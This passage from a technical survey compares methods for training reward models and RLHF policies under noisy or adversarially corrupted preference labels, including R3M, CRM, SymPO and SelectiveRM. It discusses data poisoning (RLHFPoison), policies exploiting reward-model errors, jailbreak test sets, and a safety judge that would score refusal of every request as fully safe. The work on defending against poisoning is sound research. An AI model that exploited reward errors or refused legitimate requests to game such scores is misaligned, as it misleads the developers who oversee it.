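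Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference model and β is 1. If the reward model scores the better response higher by 1, the policy chooses it 73% of the time. Trimming 20% of clean comparisons increases that margin to 2.36, as in the earlier example, and the policy then chooses the better response 91% of the time. Its KL divergence from the reference model also becomes about 3.6 times as large. If the reward model ranks the two responses in the wrong order, the same increase in margin reduces how often the policy chooses the better one from 27% to 9%.

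With a smaller β, the effect is greatest for close pairs. For the earlier pair whose labels split 51 to 49, a policy with β = 0.1 picks the slight favourite 60% of the time if the reward model was trained with the logistic loss, and almost always if it was trained with R3M at λ = 0.1. For a pair that splits 90 to 10, the policy almost always picks the favourite with either loss.

Developers can offset a uniform change in reward scale by retuning β, and GRPO cancels it automatically. But trimming can stretch some reward differences more than others, which neither method corrects.

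### When the right order is enough

Nishimori and colleagues call a reward rank-preserving if it scores one response above another whenever the true reward does. They prove that the optimal policy for such a reward has a higher expected true reward than the reference model, whatever the value of β, so the reward's scale does not matter if the goal is only to improve on that model.

A short calculation shows why. As the developer weakens the penalty by raising 1/β, the expected true reward r* changes at the rate

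dE[r*]/d(1/β) = Cov(r, r*)

which is the covariance between the learned and the true reward across the policy's own responses. If the learned reward orders every pair correctly, this covariance is positive at every β, so the true reward keeps rising from its value under the reference model.

The theorem assumes that the reference model gives every response some probability and that at least two responses differ in true reward. To show that training produces a rank-preserving reward, the paper also assumes that the better response wins more than half of the labels on every pair, and that every possible pair has some chance of appearing in the data. The last assumption is far from true for language models, because even short prompts have more possible responses than any dataset could include. The reward model therefore has to generalize, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will do so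 correctly. A filter that removes every comparison of some kind violates the assumption outright.

Improving on the reference model is also a much weaker result than being close to the best policy. For example, if the reference model is equally likely to give three responses with true rewards of 0, 1 and 4, its average reward is 1.67. A reward model that scores these responses 0, 1 and 1.01 ranks them correctly, but with β = 1 its policy has an average true reward of 2.12, compared with 3.79 for a policy trained on the true reward. Lowering β far enough would close this gap, but only because the reward model orders every pair correctly. If it orders some pairs incorrectly, a lower β can make the policy worse.

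### Policy bounds when an attacker alters the data

Mandal and colleagues prove the stronger kind of result, a bound on how much less true reward the learned policy earns than a target policy, such as the best one, when an attacker has altered a fraction ε of the comparisons. They fit the reward by trimming, then look for the policy that does best under the least favourable reward that still fits the data.

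The bound depends on how well the data cover the space of features:

- Under uniform coverage, the paired trajectories differ enough in every direction.
- A low relative condition number requires coverage only of the directions that matter for the target policy.
- A bounded generalized coverage ratio is another condition of this weaker kind, which Gabbianelli and colleagues had studied before.

The table shows how each bound depends on ε. The values omit all other factors, so they are useful only for comparing how fast the bounds shrink.

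| Coverage condition | Dependence on ε | ε = 5% | ε = 1% | ε = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | ε · exp(√log(1/ε)) | 0.28 | 0.086 | 0.0021 |
| Relative condition number, small ε | ε^(1/4) | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Generalized coverage ratio | √ε | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.010 |

Reducing the corruption rate from 1% to 0.01% shrinks the first bound by a factor of about 41, the second by only 3.2 and the third by 10. Uniform coverage has an advantage only at low corruption rates; at 5%, its expression is larger than √ε.

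Corruption does more harm under poor coverage because an attacker can change the evidence on a rarely compared feature by corrupting only a small share of the dataset, as in the earlier example about citing sources. Many different rewards then fit the data about equally well. Under uniform coverage the set of plausible rewards is small, and Mandal and colleagues need to run a robust reinforcement-learning algorithm only once. Under the weaker coverage conditions they have to search the set for the least favourable reward, guided by policy values that are also estimated from corrupted data. With an existing algorithm that returns only these values, they obtain the bound of order ε^(1/4). They improve this to √ε with a new algorithm that also estimates how the best achievable value changes with the reward.

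The bounds are too loose for language models. Suppose each response is a single step with 4,096 features. Under the paper's limits on features and parameters, two policies can differ in reward by at most 128. The third bound contains the factor d^(3/2), where d is the number of features, so at 1% corruption it is about 26,000 even without the coverage terms. Uniform coverage is also hardly possible at this size, because the squared feature differences add up to at most 4 across all directions, so coverage in the weakest direction is at most 0.001. The theorem requires coverage of at least 5ε, so it would apply only if fewer than about one in 5,000 comparisons were corrupted.

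*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to several agents with separate preferences. It bounds the sum of what each agent could gain by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. The bound is almost proportional to ε under uniform coverage and of order √ε when the data cover only an equilibrium and deviations from it by one agent at a time. The methods that achieve these bounds are computationally intractable, so the paper also gives a faster algorithm for a weaker kind of equilibrium, again with a bound of order √ε.

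### R3M with three simulated robots

Bukharin and colleagues tested R3M's effect on policies in three simulated locomotion tasks, HalfCheetah, Ant and Hopper. They labelled pairs of clips using each task's true reward and corrupted the labels in one of three ways:

- Stochastic noise draws each label from the Bradley–Terry model after dividing the true margin by a temperature τ.
- Myopic noise compares the clips mainly by their last steps. The weight of a step falls by a factor of γ for each step further back.
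- Irrational noise reverses the labels with the largest true difference in reward. At the three settings it affects 6.25%, 12.5% and 25% of the comparisons.

Training alternated between improving the policy with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and fitting the reward model to comparisons of new clips. Each run lasted two million steps, with ten random seeds per setting. The table gives the policy's return as a share of the return of a policy trained on the true reward. Results for the logistic loss are before the arrow, and results for R3M are after it.

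| Task | Stochastic | Myopic | Irrational, 6.25% | Irrational, 12.5% | Irrational, 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.79 → 0.89 (τ = 3) | 0.69 → 0.79 (γ = 0.3) | 0.94 → 0.90 | 0.84 → 0.87 | 0.09 → 0.21 |
| Ant | 0.53 → 0.66 (τ = 3) | 0.83 → 0.85 (γ = 0.5) | 0.88 → 0.92 | 0.75 → 0.82 | 0.21 → 0.26 |
| Hopper | 0.41 → 0.65 (τ = 2) | 0.16 → 0.38 (γ = 0.7) | 0.19 → 0.29 | 0.15 → 0.19 | 0.08 → 0.16 |

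R3M did better in 26 of the 27 settings tested, though many of the differences are smaller than the standard deviation between runs. R3M also had an advantage in tuning because it has an extra hyperparameter, λ, and Bukharin and colleagues selected hyperparameters by the return of the resulting policy. A developer without the true reward could not measure that return.

R3M's lead under stochastic noise is hard to explain as the removal of wrong labels. Dividing every margin by 3 produces labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, for a reward one third the size. The logistic loss is correct for such labels and, with enough data, would rank every clip correctly. R3M may lead because its margins are larger or because it is less sensitive to chance in a limited sample.

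A capped gradient helps little when errors are concentrated, as they are under irrational noise. At a 25% noise rate, this noise reverses every label on the clearest quarter of the pairs. HalfCheetah's return fell to 0.09 with the logistic loss and 0.21 with R3M, so the policy lost most of its performance under either loss even though three quarters of the labels were correct.

### R3M with language models

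For language models, Bukharin and colleagues added the offsets to DPO, so these results do not involve an explicit reward model. They trained Llama-2 7B on the HH dialogue data and on human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts, without flipping any labels themselves. Claude 3 Sonnet compared each policy's responses with those of the instruction-tuned model it started from, on 800 prompts per task. The paper reports win rates and a score based on wins minus losses. The loss rates in the table are calculated from those two figures.

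| Method | Dialogue: wins / losses (%) | Summaries: wins / losses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 59.9 / 11.2 | 57.7 / 9.0 |
| Filtering, then DPO | 55.1 / 20.2 | 62.6 / 10.5 |
| R3M-DPO | 64.1 / 11.5 | 62.1 / 11.1 |

R3M-DPO's win rate was a little over four percentage points higher than DPO's on both tasks. Its losses did not fall, and on summaries they rose by about two points. The extra wins came from comparisons that would otherwise have been ties. Wins minus losses improved by 3.9 points on dialogue and 2.3 points on summaries. With 800 prompts, a four-point gap between two win rates is a little less than two standard errors if the errors are independent, so the evidence for each task is suggestive at best.

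The filtering baseline trained a DPO model, dropped every comparison whose margin under that model fell below a threshold, and trained again. It had the highest win rate on summaries but did worse than plain DPO on dialogue, where its losses nearly doubled. R3M gave a positive offset to only 1.2% of the dialogue comparisons and 10.8% of the summary comparisons. The dialogue figure is far below the 25% or so that other methods flag in HH-RLHF, though the number of offsets depends on λ. When Bukharin and colleagues also flipped labels at random, R3M-DPO stayed ahead of DPO at every rate they tried.

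### CRM and SymPO

Zhang and colleagues used CRM both with explicit reward models and with DPO. With explicit reward models, they kept the better of the two and trained a policy against it with PPO. They report higher win rates on dialogue and summarization than with the other reward models. The DPO version has no reward model, and two policies select comparisons for each other.

The most complete results are for the DPO version. GPT-4 compared responses with reference answers on 300 prompts. The table counts each tie as half a win and shows DPO's result before the arrow and the result for the first of CRM's two policies after it.

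| Task | No added flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful dialogue | 86.0 → 88.0 | 83.5 → 87.5 | 78.5 → 84.5 |
| Harmless dialogue | 71.0 → 78.5 | 69.5 → 78.0 | 76.0 → 77.0 |
| Reddit summaries | 68.5 → 67.5 | 56.0 → 64.5 | 46.5 → 61.0 |

The best evidence that CRM protects against flipped labels comes from summarization, where it had no advantage with the original labels but was 14.5 points ahead when 40% were flipped. On harmless dialogue, its lead instead shrank from 7.5 points to 1. DPO scored higher there with 40% of labels flipped than with none, because it lost 9% of comparisons instead of 23% and many more ended in ties. The nearly contradictory labels may have kept the policy closer to its cautious starting point, since training on labels that are 40% wrong is unlikely to make a model safer by teaching it the right preferences.

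CRM also beat DPO in head-to-head comparisons on Arena-Hard. It won 34% and lost 28% with the original labels, and won 51% and lost 14% with 40% of labels flipped.

SymPO, the policy method of Nishimori and colleagues, puts DPO's implicit reward into a symmetric loss. The rank-preservation result follows almost immediately, because a policy whose implicit reward ranks responses correctly has, by definition, raised the probability of better responses relative to worse ones. Nishimori and colleagues report that SymPO also improved language models in alignment tests with noisy labels. Like the R3M-DPO tests, these provide little evidence about what would happen if a policy were optimized against an explicit reward model trained with the same loss.

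### What SelectiveRM's policies gained

Pan and colleagues used GRPO to train policies for 20 steps against four of their pointwise reward models. The reward models were trained with the ordinary method, ILDE, SelectiveRM and CSGN, which models how the label noise arises. They then tested the policies on three sets of harmful requests. Two of the sets, FFT and DAN, consist of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. DeepSeek-V3 judged whether each answer was safe. The table shows the percentage of safe answers from Qwen2.5-7B, next to each method's R² on PKU-SafeRLHF from the main experiment.

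| Reward model | R² | HarmBench | FFT | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.642 | 72.7 | 21.7 | 65.8 |
| CSGN | 0.738 | 73.0 | 21.9 | 66.8 |
| ILDE | 0.752 | 74.0 | 25.5 | 67.1 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.772 | 74.5 | 26.8 | 68.4 |

The policies rank in the same order as the reward models on all three tests, and again with LLaMA2-7B, where SelectiveRM raised the share of safe answers from 95.3% to 96.5% on HarmBench, from 78.4% to 82.0% on FFT and from 78.2% to 79.5% on DAN.

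However, the gains in safety were not proportional to the gains in R². CSGN achieved 74% of SelectiveRM's improvement in R², but only 4% to 38% of its improvement in safety across the six tests. This is likely because much of the rise in R² comes from restoring the reward scale, which GRPO cancels.

The judge's instructions count any refusal as safe, and the results include no measure of helpfulness, so a policy that refused every request would score 100%. Pan and colleagues kept the runs short to prevent the policy from over-optimizing the reward, which is sensible for training but means the test doesn't measure how SelectiveRM performs under stronger optimization.

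### Does a more accurate reward model give a better policy?

Most tests of robust reward training measure only the reward model's accuracy, a practice that Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) questioned in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*. They trained language models to answer questions, using reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness. Policies trained with moderately accurate reward models did better than those trained with the most accurate ones.

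*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin et al., 2025) offers a possible explanation for such results. Razin and colleagues prove that training is slow when the reward varies little across the policy's own responses, however accurate the reward model is. For example, if a policy chooses between two responses with probabilities p and 1 − p, the gradient of its expected reward with respect to the log-odds is p(1 − p)g, where g is the gap between the two rewards. A reward model with a gap of 0.01 is as accurate as one with a gap of 1, but its gradient is a hundred times smaller. Razin and colleagues also show that a reward model can work well for one policy and poorly for another, because different policies produce different responses. Their experiments used models with up to eight billion parameters.

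This affects comparisons between robust losses, because the losses change the gap. For the earlier pair whose labels split 7 to 3, R3M with λ = 0.1 fits a margin more than three times as large as the logistic loss, while conservative DPO's loss fits a smaller one. If a developer trains policies against the three resulting reward models with the same β and number of steps, the R3M policy will probably move furthest from the reference policy, so a better result would not show that R3M removed any wrong labels. Comparing policies at the same KL divergence, or tuning β for each reward model, would be fairer.

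Under the covariance formula, the learned reward helps the policy through its covariance with the true reward across the responses the policy currently produces. Accuracy ignores the size of reward differences and is usually measured on responses that other models wrote.

Accuracy can also understate the damage from noise. In experiments on summarization and dialogue, Gao, Alon and Metzler found in 2024 that raising the noise rate by 10 percentage points could lower a policy's win rate by 30 points. Zhang and colleagues trained one reward model without added noise and another with 30% of its labels flipped, then trained a policy against each. The policies' win rates were 74.3% and 48.7%, respectively. But in their main experiments, even flipping 40% of the HH-RLHF labels lowered the reward model's accuracy on that dataset by only about 8 points.

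Errors in the test labels explain part of the mismatch. If a quarter of the test labels are wrong at random, a perfect reward model scores 75% and one that guesses scores 50%, so every true difference in accuracy appears half as large as it is. Carefully relabelling a few hundred test comparisons would give a more informative measure, especially if the responses came from the policy the developer intends to train.

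### How optimization finds the reward model's errors

Accuracy weights every test comparison equally, but the policy favors the highest-scoring responses. Suppose a reference model produces 100 responses equally often. The true rewards of 99 of them are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the reward model scores these perfectly. The last response is harmful, with a true reward of −10, but the reward model gives it a 5. Only 99 of the 4,950 possible pairs are in the wrong order, so the reward model is 98% accurate. Yet with a penalty weight of β = 1, the policy produces the harmful response 47% of the time, and the average true reward falls from the reference model's 0.4 to −4.3. A stronger penalty of β = 5 reduces the harmful response's share to 2.4%.

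Filtering can create errors of this kind by removing too much of the data on a topic. If a filter removes most of the comparisons about drug interactions, the reward model's scores for answers on that topic will depend mostly on comparisons from other topics. It will overrate some answers and underrate others. The policy then shifts towards the overrated answers, so these errors do not average out.

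The size of this effect is easy to calculate in a simple case. Assume that the reward model's errors on a topic follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s across the reference model's responses, and that they are unrelated to the true reward. The optimal policy's responses are then overrated by an average of

s²/β

With β = 0.5, errors of size 0.5 lead to an average overestimate of 0.5. If filtering doubles the errors to 1, the average overestimate rises to 2.

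Reward errors unrelated to quality mostly use up the KL budget, pushing the policy away from the reference model without making its responses better or worse. It is worse when a filter leaves errors that raise the reward of bad responses, for example by removing the comparisons on a topic in which a clumsy but correct answer beats a polished wrong one. The covariance between learned and true reward on that topic can then become negative, so that more optimization makes the policy worse. This may have happened in RLHFPoison, where a loss filter restored the reward model's accuracy but the policy gave more harmful answers.

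In their experiment with 30% flips, Zhang and colleagues tracked the policy over training by scoring its responses with a separate, larger reward model that stood in for human judgment. The score rose consistently when the policy was trained with the clean reward model, but declined later in training with the noisy one. The noisy policy also moved further from the reference model. Smaller rewards should keep the policy closer to its starting point, so this is surprising if flips only shrink the reward scale. The noisy reward model had probably learned errors that the policy could exploit.

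Fresh comparisons can correct such errors. In the robot experiments of Bukharin and colleagues, each new round of labels covered clips from the current policy, so a behaviour that the reward model overrated soon appeared in its training data. Language reward models often train once on a fixed dataset, which makes a filter's mistakes harder to correct, so good results in robot control may not carry over to language models.

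### Model judges and small models

All the language results in these experiments depend on another model's judgment. If the judge makes random errors, the measured differences between policies shrink but keep their direction. Biases that the judge shares with the annotators are more serious. If tired annotators favoured long answers and the judge does too, a policy that learned to write long answers would appear to have improved, and a robust method that removed the bias would appear to have done harm. Zhang and colleagues randomized the order of the responses to counter position bias, but this does not correct a preference for length.

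Bukharin and colleagues used Claude 3 both to score the policies and to check whether R3M's offsets identified wrong labels. Claude agreed less often with labels that had positive offsets, which supports the method, but any error in Claude's judgments would affect both tests.

With 300 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about three percentage points, so CRM's two-point lead on helpful dialogue with the original labels could easily be due to chance. Its lead on summaries with 40% of labels flipped is too large to be due to chance.

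The policies had between three and seven billion parameters, and Bukharin and colleagues trained only small adapter layers during the preference stage. Larger models could change the results in either direction. A stronger reward model may need less filtering, but a stronger policy can produce a wider range of responses, including more that the reward model overrates.
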